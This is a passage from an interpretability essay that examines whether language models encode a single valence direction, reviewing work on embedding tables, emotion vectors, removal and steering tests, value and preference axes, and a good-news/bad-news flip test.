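|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| faulty | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| thrilling | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| dull | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| unpredictable | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each row adds up to 20, each column to 25, and the whole table to 100. If the adjectives had no connection with the words around them, every cell would contain 20 × 25 / 100 = 5. Subtracting 5 from each cell shows which pairs occur more or less often than chance, and turns each row into a word vector:

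- reliable: (3, −3, 3, −3)
- faulty: (−3, 3, 3, −3)
- thrilling: (3, −3, −3, 3)
- dull: (−3, 3, −3, 3)
- unpredictable: (0, 0, 0, 0)

Subtracting "faulty" from "reliable" gives the valence direction (6, −6, 0, 0), and dividing by its length gives about (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0). The projection of "thrilling" onto this direction is 3 × 0.71 + (−3) × (−0.71), or about 4.2, and the projection of "dull" is about −4.2. The direction correctly separates the film words even though it was built only from car words, because the last two numbers of each vector represent the subject and cancel out in the subtraction.

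This calculation doesn't represent why anybody would want a reliable car. So counts alone can produce a single valence direction that works across subjects, provided that people reuse some words of praise and condemnation from one subject to another.

"Unpredictable" ends up at zero because its uses as praise and as complaint cancel. Turney's formula gives the same answer. With "great" and "awful" in place of his "excellent" and "poor", a word's score is

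log₂ [(count near "great" × total for "awful") / (count near "awful" × total for "great")].

For "reliable" this is log₂ [(8 × 25) / (2 × 25)] = 2, and for "unpredictable" it is log₂ 1 = 0. A single fixed vector for each word can store only an average over all the word's uses. To distinguish an unpredictable plot from unpredictable steering, a program has to combine the adjective with its noun, either by storing phrases, as Turney's program did, or by processing the words together, as a transformer's layers can.

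During training, a language model makes many small adjustments to its vectors to improve its predictions, rather than filling in a table like this one. But if similar words tend to follow "reliable" and "thrilling", similar adjustments improve the predictions after both, and their vectors become partly alike. Real word vectors do contain valence. Hollowell cites a 2016 study in which Hollis and Westbury found a component that follows human valence ratings in the vectors of a skip-gram model. A skip-gram model is a simple network that learns one fixed vector for each word from the words near it.

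### Valence before any context

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, measured how much valence the older model GPT-2 stores for single words. (VAST stands for the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test.) They compared each word's vector with the vectors of a set of pleasant words, A, and a set of unpleasant words, B, and gave the word w the score

The score for a word w is its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B, divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the words in A and B.

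They then calculated the correlation between these scores and people's valence ratings. For words that GPT-2 stores as a single token, the correlation was .70 at layer 0, before any of the model's twelve layers had run, and it was no higher at any later layer. Wolfe and Caliskan cite an earlier test in which fixed word vectors from other programs reached a correlation of up to .88 with human ratings. These figures are not directly comparable with the correlations for emotion vectors, since the score uses hand-picked pleasant and unpleasant words, while the first principal component uses no labels. But they show that a high correlation with valence ratings is possible without using context.

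Next, the researchers placed words in misleading contexts, such as an unpleasant word after "It is very pleasant to think of" or a pleasant one after the opposite phrase. This made almost no difference at layer 8, where the correlation with the word's own rating was within .01 of the correlation for the neutral sentence "This is" followed by the word. By layer 11, the correlation had fallen to .55 in the misleading context, compared with .76 in the neutral one.

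So the context did change the representation, but late and only in part. This fits the lexical view quite well. It is weaker evidence against the rival view than it seems, though, because a person who perfectly understood "It is very pleasant to think of cancer" would still rate cancer as bad.

RoBERTa, another older model, also stores valence in its embedding table. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* describes sorting the table's 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters of similar vectors. It reports that in 27 of the clusters, human valence ratings were distributed in a way that random samples of words would almost never produce. In the cluster around "horrible" and "disgusting", 322 of the 340 rated words (95%) were rated below 5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 38% of all rated words in the vocabulary.

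The clusters also show how closely valence can be tied to subject. Unpleasant words are spread over several clusters, with "massacre" and "terrorism" in one, "destroyed" and "arrested" in another, and "horrible" in a third. A further cluster contains "frustration", "sadness" and "excitement", apparently because they are all feelings. These clusters could still lie at different points along one valence direction, since clustering does not look for directions. The paper also warns that a cluster with unusual ratings may reflect some other property that goes along with valence.

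In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in newer models. They built emotion vectors from short texts labelled with 27 emotions and combined the vectors' main components into a valence direction. They then ran 44,728 English words, each on its own, through Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and projected each word's activation onto this direction. At layer 6 the projections correlated with human ratings at .71, so a direction learned from texts accounted for about half the variation in the ratings of isolated words (.71² ≈ .50).

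Either view could explain why a direction correlates with human ratings of words. A direction that only sums up the valence of words should order them well. A general signal for good and bad should also respond to "cancer" or "wedding" alone, because these words name things that are usually bad or good for people. The correlation is therefore no evidence that the direction represents anything beyond the valence of words, though it is commonly taken as such.

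Sun and colleagues also offer an explanation, which they call lexical mediation, for why steering changes a model's behavior. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of compliance, such as "sure". Steering along the valence or arousal direction makes one group of words more probable, and the first few words of a reply can determine the rest. Their clearest results came from steering arousal. On one benchmark, lowering it raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86%.

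Steering's effect on particular words could explain many of the results, but it does not easily explain Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which the model chose between meaningless zone names after the steering had stopped.

### Stories as bags of words

Emotion vectors built from stories are especially open to the lexical objection. The method that Sofroniew and colleagues introduced averages over 1,200 stories for each emotion, which can turn a slight difference in wording into a strong signal. Suppose that each story contributes 100 tokens to the average, or 120,000 in total. If "shadow" makes up one token in 1,000 in the stories about joy and two in 1,000 in the stories about dread, it will occur about 120 times in the first set and 240 times in the second. Most stories won't contain the word, so a reader of any one story wouldn't notice the difference. But chance alone would typically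 change the first count by only about 11 (roughly √120), so it is very unlikely to explain a difference of 120. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion does not remove this difference, because the stories about dread may mention shadows more often on every topic.

Hollowell measured how much of the result such wording could produce, using the emotion vectors he had built from the embedding table alone. For each story he averaged the fixed vectors of its tokens, so word order and context had no effect, then cleaned the results in the same way as ordinary emotion vectors. His six versions of Gemma 2 came in three sizes, each with a base form and a tuned form trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the correlation between the first principal component and human valence ratings.

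| Model | Embedding table, uncleaned | Embedding table, cleaned | Two-thirds of the way through the layers | Rise from cleaned table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | .030 | .485 | .711 | .23 |
| 2B tuned | .029 | .485 | .764 | .28 |
| 9B base | .063 | .507 | .715 | .21 |
| 9B tuned | .074 | .500 | .777 | .28 |
| 27B base | .378 | .479 | .720 | .24 |
| 27B tuned | .380 | .479 | .772 | .29 |

After cleaning, the word vectors alone reach about two-thirds of the correlation found deep inside the models. Before cleaning, the correlation is near zero in the 2B and 9B models. Hollowell suggests that the first component of the uncleaned vectors in those models mostly reflects general properties of the tokens, probably including word frequency, which vary more than valence does. He offers possible but untested reasons why the 27B models differ.

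The cleaning lowered the correlation between the second component and arousal in all six models, so it didn't raise every correlation. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the cleaning produced the valence correlation.

Averaging over a whole story also matters, because the average picks up any valence the individual words have. Hollowell points to a 2025 study by Zhang and Zhong in which emotion probes performed at chance when they used only the embedding of a text's last token, which is often uninformative.

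His bag-of-words test raises a more awkward problem for story-based vectors. To find out whether different models arrange the emotions in the same way, he had fitted a map from one model's emotion vectors to another's, allowing only a rotation or reflection and one overall change of scale. He fitted it on about four-fifths of the 171 emotions, applied it to the rest, and checked whether each landed nearest to its own vector in the second model. Every one did when he mapped the smallest base model to the largest. This looks like strong evidence that the models have learned the same structure of emotions.

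But all the models' vectors came from the same stories. Hollowell therefore split the topics in half, building the first model's vectors from 50 topics and the second model's from the other 50. The fitted maps still matched between 87.1% and 91.8% of the emotions correctly, where guessing would match fewer than 1%. He then matched the emotions across the two halves without any language model, describing each emotion by which words appeared in its stories, ignoring their order. This matched 87.7% correctly in one direction and 88.3% in the other, about as many as the fitted maps. Taking out the single-word names of the emotions changed nothing.

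The stories thus contain enough characteristic vocabulary to identify one emotion among 171, even on new topics. Barenholtz's test with fixed word vectors supported the same conclusion for 12 emotions. Hollowell concludes that the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seemed, and describes the geometry as "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus".

The comparison does not show that the models rely on word counts. The baseline's task was easier, because it compared counts with counts and needed no map between two different models. It also tested whether vocabulary can identify a particular emotion, not whether it can separate good from bad. Still, word counts can pass this test, so a model's success on it does not show whether the model represents anything more.

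### What the layers add

The last column of the table gives evidence against the lexical case. The correlation with valence rises by .21 to .29 between the embedding table and two-thirds of the way through the model, so the shared variance rises from about a quarter to between a half and three-fifths. If the deeper valence component were only an average of fixed word valences, it should do about as well as the embedding table, but it does much better in all six models.

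The obvious explanation is that the later layers can use context. In the story where a man is pleased that his surprise party has been cancelled, the embedding table can only provide an average of the vectors for "surprise", "party", "cancelled" and the other words. The later layers can combine the words and represent how he feels about the cancellation.

The size of the rise is uncertain because the ratings cover only 45 of the emotion words. By the standard formula, a correlation of .48 across 45 words has a 95% confidence interval of about .22 to .68. The rise is probably more reliable than that interval suggests, since both correlations use the same 45 words. However, the six models are closely related and were given the same stories, so their results are not six independent confirmations.

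A defender of the lexical view can also explain some of the rise without a general signal for good and bad. Tokenizers split many words into several pieces, which may have little valence on their own. Wolfe and Caliskan found that in GPT-2 the correlation for such words did not peak until layer 8, where it reached .46. The layers must combine the pieces before they can represent the word's valence. Neurons that respond to negated words, like those Tigges and colleagues found, would add the valence of short phrases. Attention could also copy the valence of emotional words to the commas and plain words after them, so words like "the" and "table" would dilute a story's average less. All of this would improve the correlation with human ratings without requiring the model to represent whether an event is good for someone.

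The results for arousal suggest that valence may be unusually easy to predict from word associations. In Hollowell's models, the correlation with arousal ratings was only .13 to .18 in the cleaned embedding table, too weak to distinguish from chance, and rose to between .36 and .67 in the later layers. For isolated words, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of .23 for arousal, against .71 for valence. They explain that a word's valence is fairly stable, while arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word can't convey. Hollowell considers a similar explanation but says his tests cannot settle it. If this explanation is right, valence is the part of emotion a model can recover best from vocabulary alone, and tests of a general valence signal need to control the words more strictly than tests of other emotional properties.

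It is also unclear whether the valence direction in the later layers is the one from the embedding table, strengthened along the way, or a different one that follows the same ratings. Hollowell proposes measuring the angle between the two, then altering activations along the embedding table's direction to see whether valence in the later layers changes. If valence changed by more than general disruption would explain, the later signal would depend at least partly on the valence of individual words. Otherwise, the later layers would have to be getting valence from something else in the text. He has released the vectors needed to measure the angle, but did not carry out either test.

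## The case that valence is several signals, or part of a broader one

Hollowell's proposed test compares a valence direction in the embedding table with one in the later layers, so it assumes that the later layers have a single valence direction. Most of the arguments so far also assume this, but the direction may be an average of several signals, or part of a signal that covers more than good and bad.

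Tigges and colleagues asked whether they had found a universal sentiment direction, or only the first principal component of several directions that a model uses for different sentiment tasks.

A small example shows why several valence signals are hard to tell apart from a single one. Suppose a model represents the quality of films along a = (0.8, 0.6) and the outcome of personal news along b = (0.8, −0.6). A good film adds a to the activation and a bad film subtracts it, and personal news does the same with b. The cosine between a and b is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so the two signals are mostly different. But the direction (1, 0) separates good from bad in both kinds of text, because good texts project to 0.8 and bad ones to −0.8. A researcher who pools films and news will find (1, 0) using either mean difference or principal components, although neither signal lies along it.

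Removing (1, 0) leaves 0.6 for a good film and −0.6 for good news. A new probe trained on films would still classify every film correctly, but it would misclassify every piece of news.

### One axis or two

Models may instead have separate signals for good and for bad. Tigges and colleagues showed algebraically that this is partly a matter of description. Besides the sentiment direction, they had found a direction for emotionally loaded words of either kind, which corresponds to salience. If v is the valence direction and s is the salience direction, then p = s + v is a direction for good things and n = s − v is a direction for bad things. Conversely, s = (p + n)/2 and v = (p − n)/2. Both pairs of directions span the same plane, so we can't tell from the geometry whether a model has a single axis from bad to good or a separate one for each.

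The algebra does show that one number isn't enough to represent valence. "I got the job, but my father is ill" adds p to the activation for the good news and n for the bad, which sum to 2s. If s and v are perpendicular, the projection of this sum onto v is zero, as it is for a sentence about an ordinary email. A monitor that reads only v would then be unable to tell the two sentences apart.

The two descriptions can also imply different things about how the model works. The model might compute good and bad news at different depths, as Venkatesh reports for small models, or use p to produce congratulations and n to produce condolences. Only interventions on the activations can test this.

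The angle between p and n also indicates how large v is relative to s. If s and v are perpendicular and have lengths S and V, the cosine between p and n is (S² − V²)/(S² + V²). When S and V are equal, the cosine is 0, and the directions for good and bad are unrelated. When V is three times S, the cosine is −0.8, and good and bad are nearly opposite ends of one axis.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports a result close to the second case. Researchers trained language models to navigate a maze, rewarding some outcomes and punishing others. They computed a vector for rewarded paths and another for punished paths, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Subtracting the overall average would guarantee this if there were only two groups, so the researchers included a third group of paths that ended on a neutral tile. The reward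 and punishment vectors were still nearly opposite when measured from this neutral group. But the averages of the three groups formed a triangle rather than a straight line, so reward and punishment seem to share something that neutral outcomes lack, as they would if s were small but not zero.

### What remains without the direction

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* built a valence direction in Qwen3-4B from short stories about nine emotions. On its own, the direction sorted sentences from film reviews with a score of 0.832. In the earlier removal test, a new probe for sentiment scored 0.907 without the direction and 0.909 with it.

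Both results are possible only if other directions carry much of the same information. The small drop was still 9.8 standard deviations beyond the effect of removing random directions, so the direction does carry some sentiment. The paper concludes that it is "not the sole sentiment-bearing direction."

This can be consistent with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that Pythia-2.8b classified reviews little better than chance once their direction was removed. A retrained probe measures what information remains, while a model's answers depend on what its later layers use. Suppose the activation is (z, z), where z is 1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, and the later layers use only the first number. Setting that number to zero reduces the model's accuracy to chance. A new probe can still use the second number to sort every review correctly, but the later layers can't, because their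 weights are fixed.

The two studies also removed different kinds of direction. Tigges and colleagues fitted theirs to control the model's output. The direction in Qwen3-4B is only the one along which the nine emotions differ most, and the later layers may hardly use it.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports much larger losses from removing a direction built in the same way. Radwan removed it at every layer and token, then classified film reviews with a probe trained on the unaltered activations. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84.4% to 68.6% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 87.6% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

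These losses show how much the old probe relied on the direction, but not how much information a new probe could recover. They also don't show how the model itself would judge the reviews, since the answers came from the probe.

The fall to 50.5% might even come from a shift in the activations rather than a loss of sentiment information. Suppose good reviews project to 5 on the direction and bad ones to 3, so the probe puts its threshold at 4. Removing the direction moves every review to 0, and the old probe will call them all bad unless other directions make up the difference. Removing random directions is a poor control for this, because the average projection onto a random direction is usually close to zero, so removing it causes little overall shift. Tigges and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing each projection with the average rather than with zero.

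Radwan also steered models with the direction. This changed the sentiment of the text that Llama and Mistral models generated, but had no measurable effect in Qwen and Gemma models. So in Qwen models, a probe can rely heavily on a direction that gives little control over what the model writes.

All of these removal tests used film reviews, so what remains after removal could be either a second copy of a general valence signal or a signal that applies only to reviews. The example of films and personal news suggests a way to find out, which is to train a new probe on what remains and test it on a different subject. If the probe works there, the model has spare copies of a general valence signal. If it fails or reverses, the removed direction was an average of narrower signals.

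### Larger models use more directions

The first principal component also accounts for a smaller share of the variation among emotion vectors in larger models. Hollowell had registered the opposite prediction before collecting the data. In the base versions of Gemma 2, the share was 31.6% at 2B, 29.8% at 9B and 26.7% at 27B, and in the tuned versions it fell from 31.9% to 27.3%. The component's correlation with human valence ratings hardly changed.

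He also calculated how many directions effectively share the variation, using the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along component i. The ratio equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. In the base models it rose from 6.9 at 2B to 8.4 at 27B. The larger models spread the differences between emotions over more directions but did not blur the emotions together, since a simple classifier picked the right emotion for new stories about equally well at every size.

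This is weak evidence that valence divides into several signals, because the extra directions could distinguish, for example, grief from fear while a single direction still distinguishes good from bad. The models differ in training method as well as size, since Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model and trained the 27B model from scratch. The share also may not keep falling as models grow. Sofroniew and colleagues found 26% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is presumably much larger than the 27B model. The result does show that a study of the first component alone leaves out more of the emotional structure in the 27B model than in the 2B one.

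### Good and true

A valence direction could also be part of a broader signal. Lu and colleagues looked for one that covers judgments in general. They gave Alibaba's mid-sized model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one version the model answered A for support or B for oppose, and in another it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, just before the answer, and computed the first principal component of the activations for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half.

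The components from the two answer formats were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of .761. At that layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at .892 with the model's decision to support or oppose. No other component's correlation reached .3. Lu and colleagues call the first component the Valence-Assent Axis, with "assent" meaning agreement with a claim.

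Steering along the axis changed the model's judgments on other tasks. Steering towards "support" made the model judge news headlines as more positive. It also made the model favour the pleasant word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", which the researchers presented after a string of X's. It had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

To compare the axis with valence, the researchers had the model label single words as positive or negative, and took the first principal component of its activations. They did the same for truth, using statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", which the model had to label right or wrong. They projected the activations from each task onto both the task's own axis and the original one. The two sets of projections correlated at .964 for the words and .995 for the alphabet statements. A similar test with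 sums such as "1+2=4" gave .988.

Projections onto two axes can correlate perfectly even when the axes point in different directions, so these correlations don't show that the axes are almost identical. Suppose all the activations in a task lie on a line, at (t, 0) for different values of t. Projecting them onto (1, 0) gives t, and projecting them onto (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6t. The projections correlate at 1, although the axes are 53 degrees apart. A similar effect is likely here, because each task's axis is defined as the line along which its activations vary most.

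Lu and colleagues also correlated the entries of the axes and got much lower figures, .556 for valence and .640 for truth. If the entries average about zero, this correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between the axes, so the axes are roughly 56 degrees apart for valence and 50 for truth. The other seven models show the same gap between the two measures.

| Model | Valence: projections | Valence: axes | Truth: projections | Truth: axes |
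|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .991 | .617 | .999 | .804 |
| Mistral-7B | .873 | .327 | .947 | .521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .992 | .684 | .989 | .660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .985 | .555 | .741 | .382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .993 | .677 | .950 | .511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .964 | .556 | .995 | .640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | .861 | .473 | .994 | .526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .950 | .595 | .988 | .606 |

The truth axis and the Valence-Assent Axis overlap in every model, and the overlap is real, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But the overlap is partial. With a cosine of .64, only about 41% of the truth axis's squared length lies along the Valence-Assent Axis (.64² ≈ .41).

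Partial overlap also weakens steering as a test of whether value and fact share machinery. If two axes have a cosine of .64, pushing an activation one unit along one axis also moves it .64 units along the other. Pushing along the value axis would therefore change factual answers even if most of the machinery for facts were separate.

### Agreement, or the coming answer

Because the researchers read the activations just before the answer, the axis might represent only the answer the model is about to give. Their controls rule out the simplest version of this, in which the axis depends on one particular token. The answers were A and B in one task, M and N in another, digits in others, and "right" and "wrong" for the alphabet. The neutral word pairs also make it unlikely that steering just favours one of the two options.

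However, a more general signal for "yes" would also pass most of these tests. In the prompts, A always means support, M always means positive, and "right" always means that the statement is true. No prompt reverses the question by asking whether a statement is false or a word is unpleasant. The choice between pleasant and unpleasant words is harder to explain as a "yes", because it involves no claim to accept, though people also use "correct" to agree.

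The alphabet task gives more direct evidence. In seven of the eight models, projections onto the truth axis predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the correct answers. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B got 51% of these questions right, which is no better than guessing, yet the projections perfectly separated their answers of "right" from their answers of "wrong". In those two models, the axis tracks the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

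Qwen2.5-72B is the exception. It answered 78% of the questions correctly, but its projections separated true statements from false ones with a score of .999, compared with .938 for its own answers. The axis therefore seems to represent the right answer in many cases where the model gives the wrong one, which is hard to explain if the axis signals the answer the model is about to give.

Steering also changed the reasons that models gave. Lu and colleagues asked models to explain their reasoning before answering, and pushed them away from the correct answer. When asked about alphabetical order, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes before "house". When pushed towards "no" on a question about toads and frogs, it listed differences between the animals, and when pushed towards "yes", it explained how they are related. On factual questions, false but internally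 consistent arguments became more common in all eight models when the push opposed the truth. (The alphabetical task could be run on only four, because the others made too many mistakes without steering.)

A signal for accepting whatever a statement claims could produce whole arguments without representing what is good for anybody. A signal that only promoted the word "yes" would not easily produce them.

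Agreement and valence often differ in ordinary text. A model can accept "The scan found a tumour" as true although it is bad news, or reject "The scan was clear" as false although it would be good news. In the value statements, agreement and valence tend to match, since a model will usually support what it treats as good. A better test would cross good and bad news with true and false claims, and measure whether the axis tracks the patient's situation or the model's acceptance of the sentence. Until someone does this, the Valence-Assent Axis is better evidence for a general signal of agreement than for a general signal of good and bad.

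### Being on the right track

A related signal may track whether the model's current attempt at a task is going well. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-8B, using games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games. From each game, Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule. They subtracted Qwen's average activation before the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule from its average activation after that point.

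The resulting direction separated the two parts of the paragraph with a score above 0.95 for rules the researchers had not used to build it. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so the direction could partly reflect position, which weakens this evidence. The tests outside the game are more convincing.

In one experiment, the model worked on 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the researchers then added the question "Do you think your answer is correct?" The projection was higher on "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. Steering in the positive direction likewise made "yes" more common for the first question and less common for the second. This control, which the Valence-Assent Axis lacks, shows that the direction is more than a signal for "yes".

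Positive steering also made the model less likely to stop and reconsider, while negative steering made it backtrack more often and write longer, more heavily commented code. The projection was higher on correct solutions to programming problems than on corrupted versions of the same solutions, especially when the researchers had shuffled the lines. The topic can't explain this difference, since both versions addressed the same problem.

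The evidence for a separation from sentiment is less direct. Jiang and colleagues ranked 55,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The lowest-scoring requests included "is Taiwan China?" and one for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*, and the highest-scoring asked the model to extract figures from a text in a fixed format. Neither the *Swan Lake* request nor the extraction requests are especially sad or happy, so this ranking looks more like confidence than sentiment.

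In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to choose one preferred word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. When the model gave that word as its answer, the word had the highest projection of the options in 21% of tests before training and 36% after. Its projection did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's message, and steering to raise a word's value in that message did not make the model choose it more often. This suggests that the direction reflects how well the model's own answer is going, rather than how good the word or the thing it names is.

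The maze experiment suggests that this kind of signal still overlaps with emotional valence. The researchers built the maze from emoji without obvious emotional associations, so the maze itself should not have supplied any valence. Yet the vector for punished paths aligned with negative emotion concepts and made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering with it made models describe themselves negatively, express doubt about their answers and refuse requests. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that these effects were present in the models before any maze training, and concludes that the training used an existing signal for how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

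If valence is part of a broader signal for whether things are going well or badly, the model represents "my attempt is failing" and "she felt desperate" in partly the same way. A direction built only from stories about people would then capture just part of that signal. But the overlap wouldn't show that the model treats its own failure as a kind of emotional event, because it could also come from the many texts in which people who fail feel bad.

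### Preference

A model might also represent which option it favours. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, ranging from mathematics problems to harmful requests. They used the choices to assign each task a utility, which is higher the more readily the model chooses the task. They then trained a probe, w·x + b, to predict the utility from the activation x at the end of the task's description. The vector w is the preference vector.

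A probe like this could learn that mathematics problems are popular and harmful requests are not, without representing preference at all. To test this, the researchers trained it on 13 of 14 topics and applied it to the remaining one. Averaged over the held-out topics, the predictions for Gemma correlated with true utilities at .834, slightly below the .867 for familiar topics. In an earlier version of the work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe that used only a general-purpose encoding of each task's text reached .35 on new topics, against .82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. The activation probe still did better when the later version used a stronger text encoder for the comparison.

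Gilg and colleagues also changed what the model preferred without changing the task. Adding an instruction such as "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and across many such instructions the change in score correlated at about .95 with the change in the model's choices. They then paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless version scored 4.52 points higher on average under Gemma's usual persona, but the harmful version scored 1.15 points higher when they told the model to play an evil character. A probe built on the text encoder favoured the harmless version in both cases.

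This reversal separates preference from sentiment more clearly than any other result in these studies. A request to hurt somebody is more attractive to an evil character, even though its text is no more pleasant. A single direction might therefore represent valence from the point of view of whichever character the model is playing.

The evidence for that is incomplete, though. The evil character's utilities correlated at −.146 with the usual persona's, and the probe predicted them at only .243. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, rather than instructing it to be one, probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the usual persona in either direction.

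Steering with the vector can control Gemma's choices. When the vector was added to the description of one task and subtracted from the other, the chance of choosing the first task was about 99%, and with the signs reversed it was about 1%. Random directions had no effect. The same approach did not work in Qwen, so its preference vector may be another direction that a probe can read but that has little effect on behaviour.

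The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, although Gilg and colleagues had trained it only on choices between tasks. Lu and colleagues found a similar overlap between good and true. But there may be a simpler explanation than the model representing "true" and "good" in the same way. Developers train assistants to be accurate, so an assistant should prefer to say true things, and the vector may reflect that preference.

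Even preference may not be one signal. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all predicted preferences on tasks like those in the training set. They claim that a preference direction exists, but not that it is unique.

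## Holding the topic fixed: the accepted and rejected experiment

Gilg and colleagues held the topic fixed by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones. In May 2026, Venkatesh applied the same idea to good and bad news. He wrote short messages meant to change the outcome but keep the situation the same, then measured how three small models responded and which layers the response depended on.

### Three messages about one situation

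The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which have 16, 28 and 36 layers. Their developers had tuned all three to follow instructions. Venkatesh gave them 100 pieces of good news and 100 pieces of bad news from academia, careers and personal life. Each piece of good news shared a neutral baseline with a piece of bad news, as in these examples:

| Neutral baseline | Good news | Bad news |
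|---|---|---|
| "I just received an email about my PhD program today." | "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today." | "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today." |
| "My contract renewal came through this week." | "My contract was renewed with a significant pay increase." | "My contract was not renewed and I was let go this week." |
| "I received my biopsy results from the clinic." | "My biopsy results came back completely benign." | "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment." |

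To score a response, he looked at the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. He compared a set P of ten warm words, such as "congratulations", "happy" and "wonderful", with a set N of six others: "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". He calls these words anchors, and leaves out any that a model splits into several tokens. The score is the average log probability of the warm words minus that of the others:

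score = (1/|P|) Σ log pᵢ − (1/|N|) Σ log pⱼ

The score gap is a message's score minus its baseline's score. Suppose that after the neutral email, the average log probability is −9 for the warm words and −7 for the others, and that after the acceptance it is −5 for the warm words and −8 for the others. The neutral email's score is −9 − (−7) = −2 and the acceptance's is −5 − (−8) = 3, so the gap is 5. Relative to the other words, a typical warm word is about e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely after the acceptance as after the neutral email.

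The average gap for good news was +2.66 in Llama, +4.79 in the smaller Qwen model and +6.27 in the larger one. For bad news it was −3.39, −3.97 and −9.45. So the models responded in the right direction on average. But a gap only measures a change from the baseline, so a model could become less likely to say "congratulations" after a rejection and still say it.

### What the flip test adds

Venkatesh argues against topic detection mainly with a flip test. A pair flips if the good news scores above the shared baseline and the bad news scores below it. This happened for 69% of pairs in Llama, 80% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% in Qwen2.5-3B.

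He compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, which is too high and makes the result look weaker than it is. A model that responded only to the topic would give the acceptance and the rejection the same score, so both would fall on the same side of the baseline and no pair would flip. If the signs of the two gaps were independent coin tosses, 25% of pairs would flip. If the three scores were unrelated random numbers, the rate would be 17%, because only one of their six possible orders counts as a flip. The rate would be 50% if good and bad news always moved the score in opposite directions but a coin toss decided which one raised it.

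The test adds little, however, to a simpler measurement in the same paper, which is how often each kind of news moved the score in the right direction:

| Model | Good news correct | Bad news correct | Flips if errors are independent | Possible range of flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 67–79% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 78–86% | 80% |
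| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 84–89% | 85% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it, for example .79 × .88 ≈ .70. The range comes from counting errors. Llama got 21 pieces of good news and 12 pieces of bad news wrong, so at most 33 of the 100 pairs could fail to flip and at least 67 had to flip. The flip rate therefore adds almost no information beyond how often the models got each kind of news right.

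The same thing happened in a smaller version of the experiment, with 50 pairs and two of the models, which Venkatesh described in the blog post *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* Llama was right on 92% of the good news and 78% of the bad, which gives a product of 72%, and 70% of pairs flipped. For Qwen2.5-3B the product was 85% and the flip rate 84%. (Llama did better on good news in this version and better on bad news in the later one, so its results seem to depend a good deal on the choice of messages.)

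The blog post describes the flip test as a patching experiment, but the paper computes it from the models' ordinary outputs. A flip therefore shows that the model responds to the outcome, but not how it does so. Venkatesh concludes that the models encode valence as "a separable internal variable", but that claim would need evidence from the activations.

The flip test rules out topic detection, but a keyword detector would flip every time on the PhD messages, because a model can learn a different response to each keyword. The blog post's argument that such a detector would flip only about half the time doesn't account for this.

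### "Not renewed" and "positive"

Some of the messages are harder for a keyword detector to classify. "Renewed" appears in both the good and the bad news about the contract, so a fixed response to that word could not distinguish the two. "Positive" is usually a pleasant word, but a positive biopsy result is bad news.

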